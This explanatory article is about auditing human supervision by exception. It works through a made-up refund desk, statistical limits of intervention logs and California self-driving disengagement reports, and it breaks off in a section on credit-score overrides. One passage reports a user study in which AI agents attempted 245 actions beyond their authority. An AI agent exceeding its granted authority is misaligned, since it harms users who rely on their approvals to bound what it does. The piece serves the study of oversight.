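# Auditing human supervision when supervisors intervene rarely and choose the cases themselves

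## What supervision by exception is and what its log records

In supervision by exception, a system acts on its own and a human steps in only when a case seems to need it. Fraud screening and content moderation often work this way. The system may be software that follows fixed rules, a statistical model, or an AI agent, which is a program that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as e-mail or a payment account. An intervention is any act by which the supervisor stops, changes, reverses or takes over one of the system's decisions, and the intervention log records these acts. Some logs also list the cases in which the supervisor did nothing. An auditor checking whether the supervision works will tend to start with the log because it already exists.

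*To Intervene or not to Intervene*, a 1999 study of air traffic control by Dekker and Woods, traces supervision by exception to management writers of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Frederick Taylor advised in 1911 that a manager should receive only condensed reports, and that an assistant should first go through them and point out the exceptions, both the especially good and the especially bad. Engineers applied the scheme to human-machine systems in the mid-1970s, with a computer in the assistant's place. The scheme saves the manager's attention, but the assistant or computer makes the first decision about what counts as an exception.

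### Approval, exception and aggregate review

In supervision by exception, work proceeds without approval and the supervisor steps in only when something seems to need attention. The attendant at a row of self-checkout tills supervises this way, letting customers scan and pay by themselves and walking over when a light flashes or somebody looks stuck. A pharmacist who checks every prescription before the medicine leaves the counter is instead approving every decision. A bus company manager who reads last month's punctuality figures and redraws the timetable is reviewing aggregates afterwards, without looking at individual buses.

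*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) uses the common labels for these arrangements, human in, on or over the loop, and describes how each one fails: approval becomes rubber-stamping when volume is high, supervision by exception depends on vigilance, which fades, and aggregate review detects harm to individuals late. The labels don't have fixed meanings, though. *Human Agency and Oversight*, a guide to trustworthy AI, uses "on the loop" more broadly, to cover intervention during a system's design as well as monitoring once it runs.

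A finer scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, which Dekker and Woods reproduce, separates supervision by approval from supervision by exception. At level 5 of ten, the machine carries out a suggestion if the supervisor approves. At level 6, the supervisor has a limited time to veto before the machine goes ahead. At level 9, the machine acts and then informs the supervisor only if it "decides to", so whether she learns of the case depends on the system she is supervising.

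People seem to move from approval to supervision by exception when they are busy, even if they prefer approval in principle. The survey *Automation management strategies* asked 206 airline pilots about both arrangements, which it called management by consent and management by exception. The pilots strongly preferred consent, mostly to keep control, but leaned towards exception when time was short, workload was high and the task was less critical. The survey measured preferences, so it doesn't show which arrangement catches more errors. Users of AI agents face similar pressure. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe approval fatigue, in which users approve so many prompts that they stop paying close attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by the AI company Anthropic which suggest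 that experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupt their agents more often, which roughly fits a shift to supervision by exception. The shift is far from complete, since a study of 86 deployed agent systems, summarised in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), found that 68% run for at most ten steps before a human intervenes.

### How a case reaches the log

An online shop might use software to decide refund claims. The software pays or refuses each claim and e-mails the customer, while a supervisor at a screen can stop or reverse any decision. Suppose it wrongly refuses a £30 refund to a customer whose parcel never arrived. This error appears in the intervention log only if the case comes to the supervisor's attention, she notices the problem and decides to act, and a person or system records what she did. Cases drop out at each stage, mostly for reasons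 other than chance. This non-random sorting of cases into those with and without an intervention is called selection. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists a similar sequence of preconditions for oversight: the cues must be available, and the overseer must detect them, interpret them and be able to act on them.

The system chooses which cases to show based on someone's earlier guess about what trouble looks like. Suppose the shop's software raises an alert on refunds above £200 and on claims where its confidence is low. The £30 refusal, made with high confidence, triggers no alert. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) against assuming that automated systems will hand over their atypical cases. A system can register high uncertainty and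 still carry on if its designers gave it no way to defer to a person. Dekker and Woods similarly object that alarms move the criterion for intervening into a device, where the threshold is typically too early or too late.

A deeper problem is that alerts detect what Dekker and Woods call anomalies, which are deviations in the underlying process. They reserve "exception" for a judgement that whoever is in charge of the process is handling it badly. Most of the large refunds that an alert flags may be correct, and the wrongful refusal of an ordinary claim triggers no alert because it isn't an anomaly. Even an attentive supervisor will therefore miss errors that look normal unless she looks beyond her alerts.

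Supervisors must also notice errors, and people overlook errors that are in front of them. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in the journal *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, regardless of their experience. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a user study of AI agents, reports a similar result for a different task. In one condition, 35 participants wrote standing rules for what an agent could do, and the agent then attempted 245 actions that exceeded its proper authority. Of these, 148 went through, including 133 that the participant had approved when the agent asked. Judging a single action on request should be easier than spotting a bad one unprompted. The count does not distinguish participants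 who missed the problem from those who saw it and let it pass.

Some supervisors see an error and let it pass. According to the EDPS, operators may decline to override a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right. Dekker and Woods cite a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors could not tell how a manual correction would interfere with the automatic one and frequently left anomalies to escalate. In their own experiment, four air traffic controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher worked through a failure of one aircraft's radio under the rules of a future, more automated airspace. The controllers considered taking control of all the incoming traffic, then of only the leading aircraft, then just issuing a warning, and ended with an option that did not involve them. This was a single small, untimed exercise on a static display, so it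 shows that supervisors can talk themselves out of acting, but not how often they do. In the refund desk's log of interventions, an error the supervisor saw and left alone therefore looks the same as one she never saw.

When a supervisor intervenes early, the expected problem does not occur, whether or not it would have developed otherwise. Dekker and Woods point out that intervening early therefore also erases any evidence of whether it was warranted.

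The last step is to record the intervention. The supervisor might correct the £30 by phoning the warehouse or sending a voucher from another program, which would leave the log empty. She might also press the override button without giving a reason. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, calls for them to record and analyse all overrides. It also calls for them to sample the decision logs at a set rate, such as 10%, and include different kinds of outcome in the samples. The checklist sets a standard but does not measure how many interventions go unrecorded in practice. If the log holds only interventions, an auditor cannot use it to tell a refusal that the supervisor studied for ten minutes and let stand from one she never opened.

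### Counting what the supervisor caught

Suppose the shop's software makes 100,000 refund decisions a month, of which 1,000 are wrong. The supervisor intervenes on 400 decisions, of which 300 are wrong and 100 are right. Each decision falls into one of four cells, according to whether it was right or wrong and whether the supervisor intervened.

| | Decision wrong | Decision right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
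| Supervisor intervenes | 300 (caught errors) | 100 (false interventions) | 400 |
| Supervisor does not intervene | 700 (missed errors) | 98,900 (rightly left alone) | 99,600 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

A missed error is a wrong decision on which the supervisor did not act, and a false intervention is one made on a decision that was right. Two ratios follow. The catch rate is the share of the system's wrong decisions on which the supervisor intervened:

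catch rate = caught errors ÷ (caught errors + missed errors) = 300 ÷ 1,000 = 30%

The precision of interventions is the share of interventions that fell on wrong decisions:

precision = caught errors ÷ (caught errors + false interventions) = 300 ÷ 400 = 75%

Precision and the catch rate are easy to mix up because they have the same numerator. Precision is calculated from the top row of the table and the catch rate from the left-hand column, and they can move in opposite directions. A supervisor who reversed all 100,000 decisions would have a catch rate of 100% and a precision of 1%. One who acted only on a single glaring mistake a month would have a precision of 100% and a catch rate of 0.1%.

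Research on signal detection, the study of how well people tell a signal from noise, uses different terms for the same table. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an experiment with language models as the overseers, calls the catch rate the hit rate, meaning the share of errors correctly rejected. Its false-alarm rate is the share of correct recommendations wrongly rejected. At the refund desk that is 100 out of 99,000, or about 0.1%, although a quarter of the interventions were false. The two figures differ so much because errors are rare. For the same reason, an overseer with a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 58% would catch 990 of the shop's 1,000 errors but also reject about 57,400 correct decisions, for a precision below 2%.

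The shop's auditor sees only the 400 interventions, not the full table. To split these into 300 and 100, somebody has to go back and judge whether each decision was right. That split gives the precision. Calculating the catch rate also requires the 700 missed errors, which are scattered among the 99,600 decisions that the log leaves out.

### Finding errors and improving outcomes

So far the example counts only what the supervisor found. Estimating the results requires an assumption about what an intervention does. The simplest is that it corrects a wrong decision and only delays a right one. On that assumption, the month ends with 700 wrong refund decisions instead of 1,000, and 100 customers wait longer than necessary for a decision that was already correct.

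A supervisor can find errors without being able to improve outcomes, though audits often treat the two as one question. If the money leaves the shop's account within seconds and nobody can recall it, the supervisor may flag 300 wrong payments and recover none of them. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats these as separate conditions. The overseer needs epistemic access, which is sufficient knowledge of the risk and of what would avert it, and causal power, which is the ability to make a relevant difference. An overseer who knows she should stop the system but whose stop button does not work has epistemic access but lacks causal power.

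The answers can also differ in the supervisor's favour. If each of the 300 errors she caught was a wrong payment of £500 and each of the 700 she missed was a wrong payment of £5, her catch rate is still 30%. But she has stopped £150,000 of the £153,500 that the software would have paid out in error, or about 98%.

Guidance on oversight tends to define success by results. The EDPS calls oversight effective when human involvement has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, and Gaube and colleagues judge it by whether harms become less likely and less severe. Organisations can more easily collect measures such as error detection rate and override frequency, which the EDPS checklist gives as examples of performance indicators. The checklist lists the effect on the quality of decision-making separately. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research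 seminar, likewise lists detecting wrong outputs, overriding them and long-term performance as separate measures. Override frequency is the weakest of these, because the refund supervisor's 400 interventions would count the same even if all 400 had overridden correct decisions.

An account of outcomes also has to include the harm done by false interventions. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a benchmark in which language models supervise AI agents at work, scores each supervisor by the damage it prevents, minus a penalty for interruptions. At the refund desk, the penalty would cover the 100 delayed customers. Its size relative to the benefit of the 300 corrections would depend on how much a few days' wait harms someone who was owed the money.

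## Why a log of interventions cannot show how good the supervision is

An auditor can have someone re-check the refund desk's 400 interventions, judging each original decision without knowing what the supervisor did. This gives the precision but not the catch rate, as a formula for the intervention rate shows.

### One rate, three unknowns

The intervention rate, r, is the share of all decisions on which the supervisor intervenes. Some of her interventions fall on wrong decisions and some on right ones, so the rate is a sum of two terms:

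r = qs + (1 − q)f

Here q is the system's error rate, s is the catch rate and f is the rate of false interventions, the share of correct decisions on which the supervisor intervened. At the refund desk, q is 1%, s is 30% and f is about 0.1%. Caught errors therefore make up 0.3% of all decisions and false interventions about 0.1%, so the intervention rate is about 0.4%, or 400 in 100,000 decisions.

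Epidemiologists use the same formula with different letters. A medical test detects some share of the sick and wrongly flags some share of the healthy, so the proportion of positive results combines true and false positives. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) shows how to solve the formula for the true share of sick people. In its example, 12 of 225 pregnant women in an East African survey (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test, and the formula put the true figure at about 2.4%. The calculation needed a separate study that had measured how often the rapid test was wrong. Without such outside figures, the formula has no unique solution, because it has three unknowns and the data supply only one piece of information (Lewis and Torgerson, 2012, *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*).

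Re-checking the interventions supplies a second piece, because it separates the 0.3% from the 0.1%. The auditor then knows that q times s is 0.3%. But a high error rate with a poor catch rate gives that product just as well as a low error rate with a perfect one, so two very different months can leave the same log:

| | Month with 1,000 errors | Month with 300 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Caught errors | 300 | 300 |
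| Missed errors | 700 | 0 |
| False interventions | 100 | 100 |
| Interventions in the log | 400 | 400 |
| Precision | 75% | 75% |
| Catch rate | 30% | 100% |

In the month with 300 errors, the software is more than three times as reliable as in the other month, and the supervisor catches every error. Yet the two months could produce identical logs, so the auditor could not tell from a log which month it came from.

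### How little the log rules out

The range of catch rates that fit the log is easy to work out. If m is the number of missed errors, then

catch rate = 300 ÷ (300 + m)

and m can be anything from 0 to 99,600. If m is 0, the catch rate is 100%. If every decision that the supervisor left alone was wrong, it is 300 ÷ 99,900, or about 0.3%.

Nobody would believe the bottom of that range, because it would mean the shop's software gets almost everything wrong, but the reason to doubt that comes from outside the log. If the shop's accounts showed that at most 2% of refund decisions could be wrong, there would be at most 2,000 errors and the catch rate would be at least 15%. That higher minimum would come entirely from the information in the accounts.

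Economists met the same problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when health services tested few people and mostly chose those with symptoms. In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, Manski and Molinari (2020) calculated which infection rates were consistent with the test results, assuming nothing about untested people. By 6 April 2020 about 0.5% of people in Illinois had been tested, so the infection rate could lie anywhere in a range more than 99 percentage points wide. They wrote that the tests "reveal almost nothing about the population infection rate". When they also assumed that untested people were no more likely to have the virus than tested people, the range narrowed to 0.1%–51.7%.

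An auditor could similarly assume that decisions the supervisor left alone are no more likely to be wrong than those on which she intervened. This seems reasonable because she picks cases that look suspicious. Since 75% of the interventions fell on errors, the assumption caps the missed errors at 75% of 99,600, or 74,700, and raises the minimum catch rate from 0.3% to 0.4%. The increase is tiny because the assumption only requires her to do at least as well as picking 400 decisions at random, which would catch about 0.4% of the errors.

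Stronger assumptions narrow the range further. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) revisited the pandemic problem and got considerably tighter bounds by assuming only the direction of selection. It got much tighter ones by also limiting how strong the selection was, but acknowledged that these were less credible. Limiting the strength of selection is harder to justify in an audit. At the refund desk, that strength is how well the supervisor picks out errors, which is what the audit is trying to find out.

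An auditor can still compare the catch rates of two supervisors who watch the same decisions. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* (Broemeling, 2011) considers studies in which doctors verify every positive result and no negative ones, which it calls extreme verification bias. These studies can't show what share of sick patients a test detects. If two tests cover the same patients, though, researchers can estimate the ratio of their detection rates, because the unknown number of sick patients is the same for both and cancels out. If a second supervisor watched the same 100,000 refund decisions and caught 150 errors, the auditor could say that the first supervisor's catch rate was twice as high, but not whether the rates were 30% and 15% or 100% and 50%.

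### Two kinds of missing fact

So far the missing fact has been whether a decision the supervisor left alone was wrong. Somebody can often still find this out. For example, the courier's tracking data may show that the parcel behind the refused £30 refund never arrived, even if the supervisor never opened the case.

An audit of outcomes also requires knowing what would have happened if the supervisor had acted differently. Suppose she reverses a refusal and the customer keeps shopping there. If she had let the refusal stand, he might have stayed anyway or he might have left. Checking the case later can't show which, because only the outcome after the reversal can be observed. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), a framework for studying data shaped by human decisions, treats this as a problem of intervention effects and distinguishes it from selective labels.

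Selective labels are data in which a human decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome of a case. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) formalised the idea using bail, the usual example. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases him.

With bail, releasing a person reveals the outcome. At the refund desk, mostly the supervisor's interventions reveal it, because somebody then looks into the claim, while the decisions she leaves alone stay unlabelled. At a fraud desk, outcomes can be missing whether or not she intervenes. Nobody may ever learn whether a payment she blocked was fraudulent, and the shop learns of a fraudulent payment she let through only if the cardholder notices.

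### Verification bias and how to correct it

Medical researchers have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. To measure how well a test works, they compare it with a more reliable procedure such as a biopsy. But doctors tend to order biopsies for patients whose test came back positive, so the patients with a known diagnosis aren't typical of those who took the test. The resulting error is called verification bias, and Begg and Greenes published a way to correct it in 1983.

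Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a worked example. Of 500 people who have a scan, 100 have an abnormal result, and 75 of these have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. The other 400 have a normal result, but 40 of them have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan found 50 of the 55 cancers, or 91%.

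The correction scales the biopsy results in each group up to the whole group. If 50 of 75 biopsies after an abnormal scan found cancer, then all 100 people with abnormal scans should include about 67 with cancer. If 5 of 40 biopsies after a normal scan found cancer, then all 400 people with normal scans should include 50. The scan therefore found an estimated 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%. This estimate depends heavily on a few cases. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, it would have been 77%, and if they had found only one, 87%.

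Researchers can overlook the problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, in which 26% had unrecognised verification bias. A later review found the bias in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

An intervention log is an extreme case because it contains no equivalent of the 40 people who had a biopsy after a normal scan, so the auditor has nothing to scale up. She could use customer complaints, but scaling up from them works only if the decisions customers complain about resemble the other decisions the supervisor left alone. Suppose customers complain about 500 of these untouched decisions, and the shop finds that 100 were wrong. If the auditor counts only those 100 as missed errors, the 300 errors the supervisor caught give a catch rate of 75%. If she instead assumes that a fifth of all 99,600 untouched decisions were wrong,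 the catch rate is about 1.5%. The true rate is 30%. The first estimate leaves out 600 missed errors, and the second treats people who complain as typical of people who don't.

The correction assumes that selection depends only on recorded facts. Its simplest form uses only the test result, and so assumes that chance determines which patients with the same result get a biopsy. More elaborate versions use everything on file about a patient to fill in a missing diagnosis. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) recommends these methods but warns that nobody can test the assumption with the data at hand, because that would require the missing diagnoses.

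Auditors could easily repeat a mistake from a study of a bedside test for elbow fractures. The researchers planned to X-ray patients with a positive result and telephone those with a negative result after 7 to 10 days, but some patients with a negative result had an X-ray anyway. When de Groot and colleagues used these 181 patients to correct the figures, the test's reliability in ruling out a fracture fell below the desired 97%. A shop makes much the same mistake if it investigates every intervention thoroughly but counts any other decision as right unless somebody complains.

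### When the supervisor knows more than the record

Supervisors often act on information that nobody records. Suppose the refund supervisor rarely reviews small refusals, but one morning a friend in the warehouse calls to say that a van has gone missing, and she reverses the refusals for the parcels on board. Almost all the small refusals she has reviewed now appear in the log as mistakes. The log doesn't mention the missing van, so a statistician who applied that pattern to the thousands of small refusals she left alone would conclude that the software gets almost all of them wrong.

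In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) found this in heart medicine. They trained three models to predict which patients would need a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, using electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The training data came only from patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive test of the coronary arteries. When a patient's ECG looks harmless, a doctor will probably order that test only for another reason, such as worrying symptoms or a blood result. Among tested patients, a harmless-looking ECG can therefore be associated with disease.

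The researchers measured how often a model ranks a patient who has the outcome above one who doesn't, where 0.5 is chance. The models scored between 0.740 and 0.770 among tested patients, but only between 0.381 and 0.478 among untested patients. In the untested group, they tended to rank higher-risk patients below lower-risk ones.

Part of the drop might come from scoring the predictions against a different outcome. Untested patients have no diagnosis, so the researchers checked the predictions against major cardiac events in the following 30 days. However, models trained on kinds of heart attack that show clearly on an ECG still scored 0.680 to 0.709, while one trained on unstable angina, which often doesn't show, scored 0.310. That pattern is hard to explain by the change of outcome alone, but it is what one would expect if the doctors' extra information were responsible.

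A model can fit the intervention log well and still be wrong about the cases outside it. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. It derives only a range of possible answers when the person deciding sees more than the record contains. To get a single figure, it assumes that selection is random among cases with the same recorded facts and that every kind of case has some chance of being selected.

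### Cases that nobody ever selects

That last condition can fail even if the supervisor has no private information. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that it usually fails when human judgement decides which outcomes are observed. A common correction weights each observed case by one divided by its probability of selection. If a supervisor intervenes on one in fifty claims of some kind, each of those interventions counts as fifty claims. The correction cannot account for kinds of claim on which she never intervenes, because there are no observed cases to weight.

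The example is again bail. In New Hampshire, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. If judges detain all of them, the data contain no released murder defendants. Any prediction of how they would behave if released then comes from people accused of other crimes, and recording more about each defendant wouldn't change that.

The refund desk has the same kind of gap. If the supervisor works only from the software's alerts, she never opens a high-confidence refusal of a small refund. An auditor may have a perfect record of everything she saw and did, but no record of her intervening in a case like the refused £30 refund.

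As a partial solution, De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest treating the experts' decision as the correct answer in cases where experts almost always agree. They tried this on 83,311 referrals to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. The researchers could see whether a child later went into care only if a worker had chosen to investigate. On the real data, the method made little difference to overall performance, probably because workers were rarely near-unanimous in deciding not to investigate. On partly artificial data, in which the confident decisions not to investigate were correct by design, a model trained only on observed outcomes did badly on those calls, and tests that used only observed outcomes didn't reveal the failure.

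The method may well help someone build a prediction tool when there is good reason to trust the experts. It is no use for auditing the experts themselves, because it counts an error as a correct decision whenever everyone consistently lets it through. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that consistency can come from shared misconceptions and leave that case to future work. In supervision by exception, consistency can also arise simply because nobody looked at the cases.

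### Why cases with interventions look worse

Instead of using the catch rate, some auditors will check whether cases go better when the supervisor steps in. Suppose every wrong refund decision causes a loss unless somebody corrects it in time, and right decisions cause none. The supervisor intervenes on 300 wrong decisions but is too late for 40 of them, so losses follow 40 of her 400 interventions, or 10%. She misses 700 errors among the 99,600 decisions she leaves alone, so losses follow only 0.7% of those.

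Without her, all 300 wrong decisions would have led to losses, which is 75% of the cases in which she intervened. She reduced that to 10%, preventing 260 losses. Losses are still about fourteen times as common in those cases as in the ones she left alone, but this doesn't show that she makes things worse, because most of the decisions she left alone were never at risk of causing a loss.

Medical researchers call this confounding by indication. *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care* explains that doctors often choose treatments according to how ill a patient is, so a treatment can appear harmful simply because sicker patients get it. In *Association Between Rehabilitation Frequency and Functional Outcomes After Burn Injury*, patients in intensive care had the most frequent therapy and the worst scars because they had the largest and deepest burns.

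The bias can also make an intervention look better than it is. In observational studies, some cardiac arrest patients did much better if they were taken to a specialist centre. The randomised ARREST trial found no benefit, with 258 deaths within 30 days in each group. *Young ERC Resuscitation Science Masterclass Journal Club article*, a review of the trial, suggests that ambulance crews in the observational studies may have been more likely to choose a specialist centre for patients they expected to do well. For the same reason, a refund supervisor who intervened mainly on claims that were easy to put right would look better than she was.

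Auditors can reduce the bias by comparing cases of similar size, type and software confidence, but this accounts only for differences that were recorded. If the supervisor intervened because of something in the customer's e-mail that no field in the database captures, two cases can match on every recorded fact and still have carried very different risks.

### Whether a change in the intervention rate is a useful alarm

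A manager might accept that the intervention rate can't measure the quality of supervision but still want to use it as a warning. She might argue that a sudden rise or fall must mean that something has changed.

That is partly right. In the formula, r depends only on q, s and f, so a real change in r means that at least one of them has changed, but it doesn't show which. If interventions halve, the software may have improved, the supervisor may be missing more, or she may have stopped interfering with correct decisions. Small changes may be due to chance. If interventions are independent of one another, chance alone will often move a monthly count of 400 by 20 and occasionally by 40.

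Hospitals have the same difficulty with reports of safety incidents. Regulators in England used reporting rates to compare the safety of hospitals, according to *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety* (2015). But *Getting the whole story* (2021) notes that reported incidents often reflect a hospital's reporting culture more than how unsafe its care is. *Voluntary Medical Incident Reporting Tool to Improve Physician Reporting of Medical Errors* describes an emergency department where reports went up after doctors got a new reporting tool. The study could not separate the tool's effect from that of a better safety culture, and it had no count of the errors that actually occurred.

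The number of interventions can also stay steady while supervision gets worse. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on overloaded reviewers, points out that undetected errors rise as the volume of work outgrows the time available to review it, while institutions respond only to the errors they detect. Suppose refund claims double to 200,000 a month, the error rate stays at 1% and the supervisor has no extra hours. She still catches 300 errors and makes 100 false interventions, so the log still shows 400 interventions. But her catch rate has fallen from 30% to 15%, and missed errors have risen from 700 to 1,700. A manager who watches the intervention rate instead of the count will see it fall by half and may wrongly conclude that the software has improved.

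The alarm is most useful when there is good reason to think only one of the three terms could have changed. Suppose the shop updates its software at noon, the same supervisor works with the same alerts and the same volume of claims, and by evening interventions have tripled. The update is the likely cause, but someone has to re-check the new interventions to find out whether they corrected real errors or whether the supervisor was just more suspicious of a new version. A fall to zero in a busy week is also worth a phone call, since the override button may have broken or the supervisor may be away.

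The intervention rate stops being useful as a warning sign if people have a reason to keep it low. A supervisor whose bonus depends on a low rate can earn it by looking at fewer cases. Something similar can happen by accident when researchers score AI agents by how much supervision they require. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) used a rule-based program in place of a human overseer. Their score was the number of episodes the program watched plus twice the number of interventions it made. Failures in episodes the program didn't watch don't affect this score, so the paper also reports how many failures there were when the program watched every episode.

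For human supervision, *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends combining correction rates with reviews of individual cases. At the refund desk, these reviews would have to include decisions the supervisor left alone, preferably a random sample, or they would not catch the 700 errors she missed.

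## What intervention records from working systems show

The refund desk is a made-up example, but some industries keep records of human interventions. California has collected reports of drivers taking over from self-driving cars since the mid-2010s. Lenders track how often their staff overrule a credit score, and companies that make coding agents can count how often users interrupt the agents. People regularly draw conclusions that these records don't support.

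### Takeovers of self-driving cars

A self-driving car being tested usually has a safety driver at the wheel who takes over if something goes wrong. Until 2026, California required companies to report these takeovers as "disengagements". The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a switch out of autonomous mode when the technology had detected a failure or when safe operation required the test driver to take immediate control. Companies kept the records themselves and filed them once a year. They listed the miles driven each month, the type of road, the cause in plain language, and whether the car, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had ended autonomous mode.

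The definition counts two different events together. Google's first report, which covered the 14 months to November 2015, listed 272 failures that the car's technology detected and 69 occasions when the driver decided to take over, according to Automotive Fleet. Only the 69 are cases of a supervisor noticing a problem unprompted, because in the other 272 the car alerted the driver. Neither number includes the times when a driver should have taken over and didn't.

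The last full year of reports covers more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, worked out the average distance between disengagements for three companies in Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*:

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
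| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

The group concluded that Nuro's cars, which averaged 646 miles between takeovers, could not go 700 miles without human intervention and were not ready to carry passengers. That misreads the average, since some stretches may have been much longer. The comparison between companies has a bigger problem, because the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which publishes the reports, warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) that they are not designed for that purpose.

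Chance can't explain differences this large. Zoox had only 20 disengagements, but if they were independent of one another, its long-run average would still probably be between about 39,000 and 99,000 miles per disengagement, well above Waymo's. But the companies were not counting the same thing under the same conditions. They choose their own vehicles, routes and testing strategies, and *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier analyses that found large differences in how they report. A company that tests on wide suburban roads will have fewer disengagements than one that sends the same car through a city centre at rush hour.

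The old rule also left companies to decide what to report. *Mutual Benefit* (2024) points out that it defined neither "safe operation" nor how quickly a driver had to act for control to be "immediate". Suppose a cyclist wobbles ahead of the car and the driver takes the wheel. One company might report the intervention as necessary for safety, while another might call it a precaution and leave it out. An article on Consumer Watchdog's website, *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports*, warns that some companies report events while others omit nearly identical ones, and that engineers sometimes disengage their systems on purpose to validate them.

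The reports also omit much of the driving, including simulation, private roads, other states and any service that runs under a deployment permit, which a company needs to operate commercially. If a company moves its most reliable routes into commercial service, its remaining test miles may be the hardest ones it drives. Its disengagement rate could then rise even if its cars have improved.

Following a single company over time removes some of these differences. Nuro reported 103 disengagements in 210,544 miles in 2024 and 244 in 157,561 miles a year later, so its rate per mile roughly tripled. The software may have got worse, but Nuro may also have moved to busier streets or told its drivers to take over sooner.

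Longer trends are just as hard to interpret. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reviews studies of the reports and notes that disengagements by the car tended to fall as companies gained experience, while the rate of takeovers by drivers remained high. One of the studies took this as a sign that drivers still didn't trust the technology, but the trend would be the same if drivers were correctly catching mistakes that the car's self-checks couldn't detect. Telling these explanations apart would require working out what was happening on the road at each takeover, for example by simulating what the car would have done next. A study of the reports from 2017 to 2021 found them repetitive and often without enough detail to reconstruct the situation.

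### California's replacement for disengagement reports

Companies had complained about the reports for years. Claims Journal (2020) noted that firms questioned the value of the data, though it was then the only standardised measure of the technology available to the US public. The California DMV eventually agreed, and on 28 April 2026 it announced new rules that drop disengagement reporting (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department wrote that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included precautionary and routine takeovers.

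Under the California DMV's newly adopted rules, a company reports a takeover only if the test driver was responding to a system failure. A system failure is a malfunction or degradation that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Companies must report every such failure, even if a simulation predicts that nothing bad would have happened. The reports are monthly and must give the time, coordinates and cause of each failure. The department can also ask for technical data, including sensor data from the 30 seconds before the event. The reporting requirement begins 120 days after the regulations take effect.

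This should give regulators a cleaner record of malfunctions. They learn less about the drivers, because the record leaves out the precautionary takeovers that would show how cautious drivers are. Under the new rules, a test driver's duties include watching the road, the vehicle and the automated system, and being ready to take over immediately, but the failure reports don't record how often drivers fail to perform them.

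The narrower definition may also leave out some correct interventions. Suppose every part of the car works as designed, but the software misjudges a gap in traffic and the driver brakes in time. She was right to intervene, but the company could reasonably argue that nothing malfunctioned. It has a reason to do so, because a company that wants a permit to test without a driver must tell the DMV how many system failures occurred in the previous year.

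The new reports on hard braking are more promising for finding missed errors. A company must report whenever the automated system brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 metres per second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. This applies whether or not the driver reacted. The report also includes the type of object the system perceived, with "no recognized object" as one option. An auditor could therefore look for cases where the car braked hard with no recognized object and the driver did not intervene.

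Police officers can provide similar evidence, since the new rules let them issue a notice to the company when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. But if a car failed to brake for a pedestrian and narrowly missed them, there would be no braking report, and probably no police notice unless an officer was watching.

### Overrides of credit scores

Many lenders use a statistical model to score loan applicants and accept those above a cutoff. Staff can override the result, and the lender keeps a record when they do. A low-side override approves an applicant who scored below the cutoff, and a high-side override refuses one who scored above it. In *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, told banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how the overrides perform. They said a high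 override rate is often a sign that the model needs revision.

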